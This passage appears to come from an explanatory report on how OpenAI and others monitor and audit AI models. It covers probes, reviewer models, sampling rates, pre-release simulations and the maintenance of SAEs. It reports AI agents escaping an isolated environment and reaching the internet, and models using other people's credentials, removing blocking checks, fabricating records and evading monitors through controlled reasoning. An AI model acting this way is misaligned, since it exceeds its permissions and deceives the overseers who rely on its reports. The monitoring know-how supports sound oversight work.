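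OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the checks may also slow, pause or stop customers' legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review a paused action, but a task sent through the API stops. According to Cunningham and colleagues, overhead and refusals had already limited where Anthropic could deploy its first classifiers.

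OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers: the probes, a language model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it and a final automated investigation. People respond to the alerts that remain. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* says the language model also reviews a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes let through. According to Diario TI, OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment.

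The random sample compensates for the main weakness of a cascade, which is that a case the first stage misses never reaches the second. Suppose the hypothetical company also sampled 5 percent of requests at random, and its probe missed ten cases a day. The sample would include at least one missed case on 40 percent of days, and the chance of including one within six days would be 95 percent. If the reviewer were as large as the chatbot and read each sampled request once, the overhead would be 5 percent. The company could also estimate how many cases the probe misses by multiplying the number found in the sample by 20.

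OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour from July. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face in the real incident. No independent validation of this test has appeared, according to Diario TI. A real case in September is more convincing. When a model in training found a way to reach the internet, the monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This response is fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes a day, but too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database in a few seconds.

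Monitors can cover many sessions without creating much work for human reviewers. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, roughly seven a day. Many came from employees deliberately testing the system. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, although employees can report only what they notice.

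### Tests before release

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by simulating more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that in such simulations each model continues from the same point in a recorded session, and another language model imitates the tools' replies. Because both models get the same tasks, a change in what users ask for can't explain the difference between them.

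Even 54,000 tasks are too few to find very rare problems reliably. A problem that occurs ten times a day on the hypothetical service affects one in 200,000 requests, and a random test of 54,000 requests would have only a 24 percent chance of including it. A 95 percent chance would require about 600,000 requests. Running the model on them once would take less than a third of a day's computing, but applying the 100-pass method to them would take 30 days' worth.

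OpenAI therefore also has AI agents search for failures. Each auditor agent changes the task, observes the model's response, and tries again. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can find failures that random testing would miss, but it doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary use.

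Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In one study, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how they were being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a model would misbehave.

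All these tests measure what a model does and writes, but the Astra card gives a reason to examine its internals too. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing techniques that go beyond reading this reasoning.

Methods that read activations are obvious candidates for use before release, when nobody is waiting for the results. Running the hypothetical model with SAEs on all 80 layers would take a little over a quarter of a day's computing for 54,000 requests of average length, but about 28 days' computing for the same number of coding sessions at 50,000 tokens each. It would therefore make sense to screen coding sessions with a monitor that uses less compute and run the full analysis only on the suspicious ones.

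### When the model changes

Probes, SAEs and thresholds depend on a particular version of the model. The table shows what it would take to rebuild each from scratch for a new version of the hypothetical chatbot, with the amounts of data given in earlier sections.

| Tool | Work after an update | Time on the service's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Score 200,000 harmless requests | 2.4 hours |
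| Probe | Collect activations from 3,200 short prompts and retrain | a few minutes |
| SAE, one million latents, one layer | Run the model on 16 billion tokens and retrain | 27 days |
| Labels for that SAE | Write and test them again | 3 days |

If the company updated its chatbot every month, rebuilding and relabelling a single SAE each time would take as much computing as serving all its customers. It could use less computing by training the old SAE a little further on the new model's activations, much as Google DeepMind did to adapt its SAEs to the chat versions of Gemma. The company would then have to check whether the old labels still fit.

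A company doesn't always have to rebuild its probes when the model changes. Duan's tests showed that probes usually still work after quantisation, and that realigning the activations can repair them after fine-tuning. Realignment works when the new model is a modified version of the old one. A replacement with a different design may have activations of a different width, so the company should expect to train new probes.

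A model update can make a probe's threshold wrong even if the probe still separates harmful from harmless requests as well as before. Suppose that harmless requests have normally distributed scores, and the company has set the threshold to flag 0.05 percent of them, or about 1,000 a day. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the AUC doesn't change, but the old threshold now flags 0.26 percent of harmless requests, or about 5,300 a day. The company would miss this if it checked only the AUC. To reset the threshold, it could score 200,000 harmless requests with the new model. The intended rate would produce about 100 false alarms in that sample, which is enough to set the threshold to within roughly 10 percent of that rate.

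Tools from outside suppliers can also disappear. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced an interface for exploring and steering Llama 3 8B, but since February 2026 the page has carried a notice that Goodfire has deprecated its SAE demo interface and the API behind it. A company that relies on an SAE in production should keep its own copy of the weights and labels.

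Rakuten's arrangement avoids much of this maintenance. Its detector reads activations from the sidecar, so Rakuten can replace the main model without retraining the detector, though it still needs to watch for changes in what customers write. A sidecar works for personal data because the information is in the message itself. A probe for whether a chatbot is deliberately giving a false answer would have to read the chatbot's own activations, because a sidecar can't show what the main model represents internally. The company would have to test that probe again after every update to the chatbot.
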